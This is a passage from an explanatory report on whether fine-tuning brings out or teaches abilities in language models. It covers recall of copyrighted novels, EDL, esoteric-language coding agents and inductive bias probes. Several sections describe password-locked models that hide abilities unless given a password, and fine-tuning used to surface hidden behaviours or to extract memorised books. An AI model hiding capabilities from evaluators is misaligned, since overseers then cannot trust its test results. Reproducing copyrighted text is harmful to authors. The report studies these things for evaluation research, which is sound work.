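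Coverage combines matches from many outputs, so it is a poor guide to how much of any one output is copied. Most matches were also short, with about 77% of the covered words in runs of five to nine words and 5.6% in runs of 50 words or more.

Murakami's novels do not contain the text of *Coraline*, so the models must have stored it before the fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors and got much the same coverage. Coverage was generally higher for more famous books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings. GPT-4o reproduced long stretches of *The Hunger Games* but no run of more than 15 words from Han Kang's *Human Acts*.

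An experiment on Llama 3.1, whose developers have published versions from before and after its chat training, shows that this training hid the memorised text without erasing it. Coverage reached 92% before chat training and dropped to between 10.5% and 24.5% after it. Fine-tuning on Murakami brought it back to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, released about as much of Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories released far less and produced almost no long copies. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text from pretraining reconnects the model to what it stored there. But the difference could also arise because Woolf's novels are human literary prose, unlike the machine-written stories. Fine-tuning on unpublished fiction by human writers would separate the two explanations.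 The comparison also used only one test book.

The evidence for elicitation is strong for recall. It also makes elicitation of style more plausible, because training that stops a model from reproducing an author's sentences might also stop it from writing in the author's style. But Liu and colleagues measured copied words, and a model could recite Atwood without being able to write a new page in her style.

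The distinction matters in court because American copyright law protects an author's expression but not their style. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that imitations can still harm an author's market without copying a sentence, particularly when preparing a model and generating 100,000 words costs a median of $81. Copied passages would be a more direct problem for AI companies. Courts accepted training on books as fair use in two 2025 cases, against Anthropic and Meta, and Liu and colleagues point out that the lack of evidence of copied output was a key factor.

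### Do the overlap checks answer the objection?

If fine-tuning makes a model reproduce memorised text, the readers who preferred the fine-tuned imitations might have been responding to the authors' own sentences. Among other checks for this, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared each output with the passage behind its brief using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The scores were low, from 0.16 to 0.23. For comparison, the plain summaries of book passages in the study by Liu and colleagues averaged 0.19 against their originals.

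They also searched each author's complete works for phrases from the output. The share of words in matching phrases ranged from zero, for five authors, to 10.2% for Ishiguro. Some of those words were already in the brief. The Han Kang model wrote "Live, please live", the line that the Common Reader's essayist admired. Only five words of the model's whole text matched anything in her books.

These figures make it very unlikely that wholesale copying explains the contest's result, but they are weaker evidence against copying of short passages. The imitation of Colson Whitehead shared 30 words with his books in just two phrases, so at least one phrase was 15 words or longer. There is also no baseline for how much overlap is normal. It would help to measure how often the authors repeat themselves, as Gupta and Ishihara did for reviewers, and how much the human imitations overlap with the authors'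 books.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also filtered the texts before readers saw them. When a model reproduced phrases from the original passage, they discarded the output and generated another. They say this was rare. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward wording in the final texts. The filter was right for a test of imitation without copying, but it means we can't infer from the low overlap in the chosen texts how often the models would copy without it.

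Leaving the original passage out of the fine-tuning data did not guarantee that the model had never been trained on it. One of the briefs came from a dinner-party scene in Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *Americanah*. Liu and colleagues excluded the novel from their fine-tuning data, but their fine-tuned GPT-4o still reproduced about 200 consecutive words from what appears to be the same scene.

A search for matching phrases can also miss memorised text that the model has reworded. In the Díaz passage, a woman on a beach responds to an attempted hug with "Don't". In the fine-tuned imitation she says "Please don't" at the same moment, while the human and Gemini versions shown beside it have no spoken reply. The reply may have been in the brief, or the model may have memorised the scene. The checks are therefore good evidence that the texts were not copies, but they don't show how much the models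 relied on memorised originals.

### The missing control

Comparing models fine-tuned on different authors would best distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on author A and another on author B, then give both the same brief for a passage in B's style. Readers would compare the two AI texts with each other instead of with a human imitation. Chakrabarty and colleagues had 30 author-specific models but report no such test.

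Researchers could also prompt the model trained on A to write the passage twice, once in B's style and once with no author named. If fine-tuning on A brought out a general ability to imitate, naming B should bring the text closer to B's style. If it only removed the chatbot manner, naming B should make little difference.

| Test, judged by closeness to author B | Fine-tuning taught a skill | Fine-tuning released an ability | Fine-tuning removed the chatbot manner |
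|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on B against model trained on A | B's model wins | About even | About even |
| Model trained on A, with B named and with no author named | Little difference | Naming B helps | Little difference |

The swap would need many pairs of authors, since a model trained on Ishiguro might do well at Atwood only because their styles share some features. A faster drop in performance as the authors became less alike would indicate a narrower skill.

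No published study seems to have run this swap with human readers, either on GPT-4o or a newer model. Liu and colleagues trained on one author and tested on others, but they measured recall. *EDITORS* swapped target authors but scored style with automatic classifiers instead of readers. Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models, but only with prompts. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a March 2026 New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. The quiz measured which writing people liked, so it doesn't show whether a model can imitate a particular author.

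Even a successful swap would not change the fact that models have already been trained on famous authors' work. Testing a writer whose work is absent from pretraining would avoid this problem. If fine-tuning on that writer's manuscripts produced a closer imitation than fine-tuning on someone else's, the model could not be recalling the writer's books or using a skill it had already learned for that writer. It would have learned something about the style from the manuscripts, though perhaps with the help of a general ability to adapt. The 28 writers in the study would have been good candidates, since writers at that stage usually have unpublished drafts, and they could have judged how well a model imitated their own voices.

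## Measuring whether fine-tuning elicits or teaches a skill

Two language models can have the same low score on a task before fine-tuning and the same high score afterwards, even though one already had the ability and the other learned it during fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models with hidden abilities by fine-tuning them to imitate weaker models unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models did badly at tasks such as maths and coding, and an evaluator who saw only those scores could not have known that they had the ability.

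Fine-tuning elicits a skill when it brings out an ability the model already has, and teaches one when it gives the model predictive structure it lacked. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue that teaching requires a model to take much more information from the training data than elicitation does. They propose measuring that information in bits, as excess description length (EDL).

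### Loss as the length of a message

The correct outputs in a training set are called labels. If a model gives the correct label a probability of p, its loss on that label is −log₂ p. This is also the number of bits an efficient code takes to send the label to someone who has the same model, because the code uses shorter descriptions for more likely labels. A label with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 0.87 takes about 0.2 bits. The code can average a fraction of a bit per label when it encodes many labels together.

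Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Both have the questions in a training set, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the first answer in a code based on the model's prediction, and they both train their copies on it in the same way. The improved model then supplies the code for the second answer, and so on. Bob ends up with Alice's trained model although she never sent him its weights. Her message therefore contains everything the model learned, plus whatever it still can't predict about the answers. Subtracting the unpredictable part leaves the EDL:

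EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on unseen examples of the same kind. Training may go through the data several times, but the sum includes only losses from the first pass, because Bob has all the answers after that.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels. Two models start by guessing, at 1 bit per label, and finish with a test loss of 0.2 bits. The first model needs only ten examples to get there, so its first ten labels cost 1 bit each and the rest cost 0.2:

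(10 × 1 + 990 × 0.2) − 1,000 × 0.2 = 208 − 200 = 8 bits.

The second model's loss falls evenly over all 1,000 examples, so its labels cost about 0.6 bits on average:

1,000 × 0.6 − 1,000 × 0.2 = 400 bits.

The two models have identical losses before and after training, but the second took about fifty times as much information from the data.

EDL counts only what helps with new examples. If the labels were coin flips, a model could memorise all 1,000 of them, but each would take 1 bit to encode before the model trained on it, and each unseen label would still take 1 bit after training. The EDL would be 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives some theoretical support for treating a quantity like this as information stored in the model. It studies prequential regret, a close relative of EDL that subtracts the final model's loss on the training labels instead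 of its test loss. It proves that prequential regret sets an upper limit on the length of a description of the trained weights, for a given training method and set of inputs.

A few bits can change a model's behaviour a great deal if they only have to select something it can already do. If a model could write in a thousand styles and was equally likely to use each, selecting one would take log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A model with no previous exposure to the style would have to learn its vocabulary, sentence rhythms and other features from the examples, and each would take more bits.

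### How the cost changes as the dataset grows

No fixed number of bits separates elicitation from teaching, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. It falls from the start when fine-tuning elicits a skill, because the first few examples supply most of what the model needs, but it can rise first when fine-tuning teaches one.

They explain the rise with a simplified task made up of K separate concepts, such as the meanings of K unfamiliar words. Each example shows one concept at random, and the model learns a concept the first time it appears. If learning a concept saves Δ bits on each later example of it, then

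EDL / n ≈ (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

The table compares such a task, with 100 concepts and a saving of 0.8 bits, with the model above that needed only ten examples.

| Training examples | EDL per example, ten examples suffice | EDL per example, 100 concepts to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 100 | 0.08 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.008 bits | 0.08 bits |

After ten examples, the model in the last column has learned at most ten concepts, which seldom come up in the test. The value of each example peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, then falls as more examples repeat concepts the model has already learned. Real skills don't divide neatly into concepts, but the formula shows why a rise in EDL per example suggests that a model is putting together something new.

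### What the experiments found

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2025) restricted how many of a model's weights fine-tuning could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. The pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families.

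A hundred 32-bit numbers can hold at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is enough for a short rule but far too little for a large vocabulary or a body of facts, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the frozen weights. However, "up to half" describes the best cases, and the paper presents the method only as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching.

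Pretraining appears to make such small changes effective. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), a small pretrained language model learned to classify film reviews when training could adjust only 0.43% to 0.62% as many numbers as the weights they controlled. Small networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%. The networks, tasks and criteria for success all differed, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

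*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, used EDL itself to study arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning in several model families. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large fraction of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

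Experiments that control what a model has learned beforehand provide evidence that it already had an ability, beyond the fact that it learned quickly. Without such evidence, these results would be circular. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model multiplication in operator notation, training on a later task elicited a skill instead of teaching one, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels at random, so it was not just measuring the amount of training. The models had between 1 and 14 billion weights, and arithmetic is an unusually well-defined skill, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models or for writing.

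Donoway and colleagues found a further difference when they fine-tuned with small sets of added weights, a common way to save computing power. When the model was learning a new skill, this method fell behind full fine-tuning once it had to absorb more than about 1 bit per trainable weight. For elicitation, the limit was only 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight. They do not yet have a theory that predicts these values.

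### What can distort the measure

A model may give poor answers at first because it doesn't know the required format. If every answer must begin with "The answer is", a model that begins differently will have a high loss until it learns the phrase. This raises EDL early in training for reasons unrelated to the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. Neither remedy works well for literary imitation, because paragraph length, punctuation and the layout of dialogue are partly format and partly style.

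EDL also depends on the training method. With a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, the first model in the example above might need 100 examples instead of ten. Its EDL would then rise from 8 bits to 80, although its initial ability would be the same. Comparisons between authors or between models therefore require the same training procedure.

Training for too long can make EDL negative. If the first model began to memorise its training examples and its test loss rose from 0.2 to 0.25 bits, its EDL would be 208 − 250 = −42 bits. A negative value is a sign that training has harmed the model's predictions on new examples. Stopping when the loss on unseen examples is lowest usually avoids this.

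Small errors in the test loss also matter, because the formula multiplies it by the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, an error of 0.01 bits changes EDL by 10 bits, more than the entire 8 bits in the first case. Donoway and colleagues advise researchers to report how much the result varies, especially for small datasets. A single low value is weak evidence compared with a consistent difference over many runs.

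Other measures in bits can disagree with EDL. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed the weights that fine-tuning had added and looked for the smallest file that preserved 90% of the improvement. For the same maths data, the file needed 0.41 bits per added weight with Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and 1.03 bits with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised version. Each figure refers to 90% of that model's own improvement, and a model that is already good at maths may have only harder things left to learn. The number of bits therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and a higher number doesn't always mean that the model started with less ability.

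### Asking what the model could already produce

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead ask whether the original model could already produce a behaviour within a practical budget, such as a fixed number of attempts. Without a budget, the question would be pointless, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability. Li and Liu call the behaviours the model can produce within the budget its "accessible support". Training that makes these behaviours more likely is elicitation, and training that adds new ones to the accessible support is "capability creation", which is roughly what Donoway and colleagues call teaching.

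If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model has a one in a thousand chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 1% in ten attempts, 63% in a thousand and 99% in five thousand. An ability can therefore be out of reach until the budget of attempts is large enough. Behaviours that depend on a chain of unlikely steps are much harder to reach. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts.

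Li and Liu use this idea to explain why a big improvement need not mean a new ability. A common form of training rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a good response has a probability of 0.1% and a bad one 90%, so the odds are 900 to 1 against the good one. If the good response's reward is 9β higher, training multiplies its odds by e⁹, or about 8,100, making them about 9 to 1 in its favour. The good response is now much more likely, but the model could already produce it before training.

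EDL and the sampling test can lead to opposite conclusions. A model with no knowledge of a subject can guess at random and still have a 99.9% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly at least once in ten attempts. The sampling test would count that answer as accessible, although learning the subject might take 400 bits, as in the second case above. The test is informative only for tasks where lucky guesses are rare, such as writing a working program or a long passage in a particular author's style.

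The two tests could also disagree in the opposite direction on password-locked models. Without the password, such a model might give only poor answers in thousands of attempts, so the sampling test would class the ability as beyond the model's reach. If a few training examples restored the ability, EDL would be low, indicating elicitation. The models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) also showed their hidden abilities only when given a password, and fine-tuning brought these out better than prompting. This makes the disagreement plausible, but comparing the tests directly would require measuring both EDL and the success rate over repeated attempts.

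Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single correct way to estimate accessible support. Their budget can also include search and further training, so the password-locked ability would count as accessible if the budget were large enough. EDL has a more exact definition, but it measures how much the model gained from a dataset, which is only indirect evidence of what the model could do before.

### What a low EDL leaves open

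A low EDL after successful fine-tuning indicates that the model already had most of the structure it needed, but it doesn't show whether that structure is general or specific to the target. The model with a thousand styles might have a separate skill for each one, or a single ability to vary its prose along many dimensions. Either way, selecting a style would take about 10 bits.

The existing structure could even be stored text, like the passages that models reproduced after fine-tuning on Murakami's novels. If researchers measured test loss on passages that a model had memorised, a little fine-tuning could quickly lower the loss and produce a low EDL, even if the model had no skill at imitation.

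Comparing several targets would be more informative than measuring one. If a model needed few bits to imitate Dickens but many to imitate an unpublished writer with an equally distinctive style, it had probably already learned something specific to Dickens. If it needed few bits for both, it more likely had a general ability to imitate styles, unless the unpublished writer closely resembled a famous one.

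The multiplication experiment suggests another test. Researchers could fine-tune a model on one author and then measure whether it needs fewer bits to learn a second. Some of the reduction might come only from the model losing its chatbot style, so they should also train a control model on fiction by many other authors before it learns the second author.

### Style and voice

None of these studies measured EDL for an author's style or a speaker's voice. Li and Liu suggest that adjusting a model's style is often elicitation, but they did not test this. The finding that readers' preferences hardly depended on the size of an author's corpus can't substitute for measuring EDL, because it doesn't show how quickly the models' predictions improved.

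Some experiments come close to measuring this. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes a model that was fine-tuned to stop writing stories with a plot twist. Further fine-tuning easily restored the twists, so the model had kept most of what it needed to write them. But a plot twist is only one feature of a story, and the experiment did not measure, in bits, how much fine-tuning was needed to restore it.

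In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that a model rarely shows in ordinary use by adding a small set of weights to the model and training random fractions of them. Google's Gemma 3 tends to write as if distressed after several turns of conversation. Training 5% of the added weights was enough to make it do so readily, but it needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds. In a separate comparison with other models, Gemma needed 15% to 25% to write as if distressed, so the exact figures are uncertain.

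The Greek result shows why such figures need careful interpretation. Gemma could already write Greek before training, but it did not tend to answer English questions in Greek. A model might likewise be able to write like Dickens but need a lot of training to do so without being asked. Kane and colleagues' method is therefore better at detecting an existing tendency than an existing ability.

Measuring EDL for a novelist would be straightforward in principle, because a language model already has a loss for every token it predicts. But most of this loss concerns content. A model fine-tuned on a novel learns the characters' names and the setting as well as the style, and all of these improve its predictions. Testing it on a different book by the same author would remove some of the benefit of knowing the content. Alternatively, several writers could describe the same events, so that learning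 the content would help equally with all of them.

MiniMax's method of making closer voice clones is the nearest equivalent to the random-weight experiments, as it adjusts only the numbers that represent the speaker. Researchers could calculate the EDL of the system's audio tokens for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of voice.

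## Writing code in unfamiliar programming languages

When a model learns to imitate a novelist, it is hard to separate the style from the content. Programming languages make this easier, because a tester can ask for the same algorithm in Python, which is common in training data, and in a language that hardly anyone uses. Scoring is also simpler, because software can run each program on test inputs and check the output, so no one has to judge how close the imitation is.

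These tests check whether a program works and don't measure how closely it resembles a particular programmer's work. Programmers have personal styles, and researchers in code authorship attribution try to use them to identify who wrote a program, for purposes such as detecting plagiarism or investigating malicious software. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) presents a tournament method for doing this with language models, since samples from many programmers won't fit into one prompt. The same tools could score an imitation of a particular programmer, but this research is mainly about identification. In the studies below, the target of the imitation is a programming language.

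### One task in two languages

Suppose a program has to read two digits, such as 34, and print their sum. In Python this takes two lines:

```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993, has only eight commands and no variables. A program moves a pointer along a row of memory cells, each of which holds a number from 0 to 255. This program does the same task:

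```
,>,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.
```

The opening `,>,` reads the first digit into one cell and the second digit into the next. Input arrives as character codes, so the cells hold 51 for "3" and 52 for "4". The loop `[<+>-]` adds 1 to the first cell and takes 1 from the second until the second reaches 0, which leaves 103 in the first. The code for "7" is 55, so another loop removes the extra 48 by subtracting 8 six times. Then `<.` returns to the first cell and prints its character.

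The Brainfuck program works only for sums up to 9. Given 5 and 7, it prints "<", the character with code 60, while the Python program prints 12. Printing 12 in Brainfuck requires code that works out each decimal digit separately.

### A collapse in rare languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested models on 80 short problems, from printing "Hello World" to multiplying matrices. A problem counted as solved only if the model's program passed all six tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. Two other models missed one problem in each language.

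The models then attempted the same problems in five "esoteric" languages, which hobbyists mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. The table gives the best score for each language across five models and five ways of prompting. The repository counts include public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had the language's tag in May 2026.

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged repositories | Best score |
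|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Brainfuck | A string of eight symbols | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Shakespeare | A play whose dialogue does arithmetic | 11 | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | Nested functions with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |

Every prompt included documentation for the language. The best method also ran the model's program, showed the model the errors and let it revise the program up to five times. Even so, the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter of the set. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically reliable. Even that gain might come from copying, because the examples listed for each language are answers to three of the 80 problems.

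Sharma and Chopra first took the collapse as evidence that success in mainstream languages came from "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning", as they put it on the March 2026 project page for *EsoLang-Bench*. They argued that a model that could program in general should be able to read the documentation and carry the algorithm over to an unfamiliar language. In the *EsoLang-Bench* abstract for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, they inferred from the failure of worked examples that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training, as in task recognition.

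But besides being rarer than Python, Brainfuck has a notation that is much harder to work with, as the addition program shows. A model could understand the algorithm perfectly and still lose track of the pointer. The benchmark's figures also suggest that rarity is not the only cause of low scores. Whitespace has more tagged repositories than Befunge-98, but no model solved any Whitespace problems. Brainfuck has over twenty times as many repositories as Befunge-98 but a lower best score.

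The errors also differed by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid code, and wrong answers were more common than invalid syntax. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before the program could run. Models asked to write Whitespace kept adding visible characters, such as an English introduction. The language officially ignores visible characters, but the benchmark's interpreter rejected programs containing them, which may partly explain the score of zero. However, the spaces between English words would have broken most of these programs anyway.

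In the revised paper, Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone can't explain the collapse, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and open questions in mathematics. Those results show that such systems can do hard reasoning, but the Python scores had already shown that these algorithms were not too hard. The difficulty of writing them in Brainfuck could still explain the collapse. Sharma and Chopra accept that a firm causal conclusion would require inventing a language and varying the amount of training on it while holding the complexity of its syntax constant.

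### Agents that write programs to write programs

In a June 2026 follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six coding agents. A coding agent combines a model with software that lets it edit files, run commands and keep its work from one problem to the next. The study used the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could test their programs as often as they liked and had three chances to submit each answer. After each submission, they saw only how many of six hidden tests the program had passed.

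| Agent (problems solved out of 80) | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 319 of the 320 tasks. Each agent repeated each language twice, and its scores never varied by more than two problems. The best and worst agents' average scores were 88.4 percentage points apart, compared with only 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real Python projects.

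The difference between GPT-5.4's 100% on Befunge-98 and the 11.2% reported for it in the earlier benchmark may not be due to tools alone. The first version of the benchmark paper reported the same Befunge-98 and Brainfuck results for an older model, GPT-5.2, so the two studies may not have tested the same model. The agents also had more attempts and could reuse earlier work.

The logs show that the strongest agents, GPT-5.4 xhigh and Opus 4.6, often avoided writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly. They instead wrote Python programs that output code in the target language, a technique known as metaprogramming, although nothing in their instructions suggested it.

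A Brainfuck generator is roughly a Python program that keeps track of the pointer and lets the agent refer to memory cells by name. If the pointer is at cell 2 and the next step needs cell 5, a function called `move_to` outputs `>>>`. Other functions output the symbols for clearing a cell, copying it or adding two numbers digit by digit. The agent can write the algorithm with these functions. If the Brainfuck fails a test, the agent corrects the Python and generates the program again, instead of searching through thousands of symbols for a mistake.

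Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and none was longer than 115 characters. The fourth problem was to add two integers, which could be negative or have several digits. Its handwritten 1,884-character program failed. Opus then wrote a generator in Python, which produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed all six tests. It reused the generator's functions for later problems.

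### When agents had to write the code directly

Sharma and colleagues then required the two strongest agents to write the target language directly, without using Python to generate it. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29, down from 79. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply. When the agents could write generators in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, they solved 55 and 79. The advantage therefore came from working in a familiar language, which did not have to be Python.

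The experiment is good evidence that generators mattered, but it probably overstates their effect. To enforce the ban, the researchers removed the agents' access to the command line, which has other uses, such as running a script that tests a program on many inputs. Losing those uses may have caused some of the drop.

The agents also retained some ability to write Brainfuck directly, solving 27 and 29 problems, compared with 5 for the best model in the original benchmark. Building a generator requires knowledge of Brainfuck too, since each function has to output the right symbols. The documentation supplied some of the symbol patterns needed, including how to clear a cell and copy its contents.

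On the project's web page, Sharma and colleagues report that the ban barely affected scores in Whitespace and Shakespeare, where the agents already solved problems without generators. But an appendix to the paper describes Opus building a Whitespace generator before it attempted the first problem. If both the appendix and the reported scores are right, Opus used a generator it did not need.

### Giving weaker agents the strategy

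The weaker agents may have failed because they didn't think of writing a generator, or because they couldn't build one that worked. To find out, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice, based on the work of Opus 4.6, to generate Brainfuck from Python, store numbers as decimal digits and fix the generator instead of its output. In a second condition, they also gave the agents helper code taken mostly from Opus's work. The code included functions for Brainfuck arithmetic but no solutions to the problems.

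| Agent and language (problems solved out of 80) | No help | Advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made little difference. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini did well once they had the machinery, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that these models mainly lacked the ability to build it. Haiku could not use the machinery even when it had it.

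The helper code handled a large part of the task in Brainfuck, where arithmetic on long numbers is one of the main obstacles, so Sonnet's score of 64 reflects both its own ability and code that other models had written. The Befunge-98 result is more puzzling because GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 11 to 64, even though the helper code was only a small simulator for checking programs and the model could already run its programs on the benchmark's interpreter. With the simulator, Sonnet solved 14 more Befunge-98 problems than Opus had solved on its own, so it was not simply reproducing Opus's performance.

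All six agents could edit files and run code, but these tools were not enough by themselves, since Kimi K2.5 solved only 36 of the 320 tasks. Sharma and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could run its code on each problem, from three to unlimited. More runs helped Opus in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Haiku's scores stayed near the bottom regardless of the limit. The software around the model mattered much less. Opus and GPT-5.4 xhigh each solved only one or two fewer problems per language when run in a different agent program.

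### The model alone and the model with tools

A working Brainfuck program from Opus 4.6 was therefore poor evidence that the model was skilled at writing Brainfuck, since more than half of its successes disappeared when it had to write the code directly. The failures in the original benchmark showed that models could not write these languages from documentation with at most a few rounds of feedback. They did not show that models lacked general programming ability, because some models could apply what they knew about programming to the same problems when they had tools.

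Anyone reporting a score for code has to state whether the code came from a model alone, a model that could run its programs, or a model that could also write generators or use someone else's helper code. Which setup to test depends on the question. A company that wants working code in its in-house language should test the complete agent, because it doesn't matter whether the code came from a generator. A researcher who wants to know what the model's weights contribute has to test the agent both with all its tools and with restricted tools, and report both results.

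The generators also complicate the division between specific and general skills. An agent's skill in Python is specific to a familiar target, but here the agent used it as part of a general method for handling unfamiliar ones. The choice of familiar language may affect how well this method works. After switching from Python to Rust, Opus solved nine fewer Brainfuck problems, but GPT-5.4 solved as many as before.

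Some of this adaptation may still rely on recall. Hobbyists have long written programs that generate Brainfuck, so the models could have picked up the idea in training. All four languages are public, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of the strongest models. Sharma and colleagues propose testing agents on a newly constructed language, which would avoid this problem. Giving that language two notations, one like Python's and one like Brainfuck's, would help separate the effect of unfamiliar rules from the effect of awkward symbols. If an agent did well only when it could write generators, whichever notation it was given, it would be relying on its tools to cope with the new rules as well as the symbols.

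## Testing which rule lies behind accurate predictions

A working Brainfuck program doesn't show whether an agent wrote it directly or generated it from Python. Similarly, accurate predictions don't show how a network made them. A network trained on planetary orbits may predict the next point correctly by computing the pull of gravity, continuing a curve, or using similar orbits it has stored. Orbits make a good test case because physicists know the rule that produces them, so a tester can compare the network's behaviour with that rule.

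### How the probe works

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a test called an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is the kind of rule a learner tends to settle on when several fit the data. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so how a model extends the examples to new cases is evidence of which rules it favours.

The tester starts with a proposed rule that assigns every input to a "state". In a board game, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting board. The tester then invents a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state, fine-tunes a copy of the model on it and records the copy's answers for new inputs. For games, Vafa and colleagues did this with 100 datasets of 100 examples each. They did not mark the answers right or wrong, because a few examples can leave the right answer for a new state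 open. They checked whether the answers followed the states, using two scores:

same-state score = P(same answer, given that two inputs share a state)

different-state score = 1 − P(same answer, given that two inputs have different states)

Here is an invented case with four inputs and two states. A counter starts at position 1 on a track with two positions, and each input is a list of its moves. The dataset has two examples, "stay", labelled 0, and "stay, right", labelled 1. The last three columns show how three learners would answer.

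| Moves | Final position (the state) | Goes by position | Goes by number of moves | Always answers 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| stay, right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two pairs of inputs share a state, and four pairs have different states. The learner that goes by position gives matching answers within both same-state pairs and different answers within the other four, so it scores 2/2 = 1 and 4/4 = 1. The learner that counts moves fits the two examples just as well, but it scores 0/2 = 0 and 2/4 = 0.5. The constant answer is the same for every input, so it scores 2/2 = 1 on the first measure and 0/4 = 0 on the second.

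In the full probe, each state gets a random label, so two states often share one. Even a perfect learner would then give two different states different answers only about half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences totalling 20 billion tokens. Each sequence recorded the positions of the one to ten planets in a different solar system, at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated each bin as a token.

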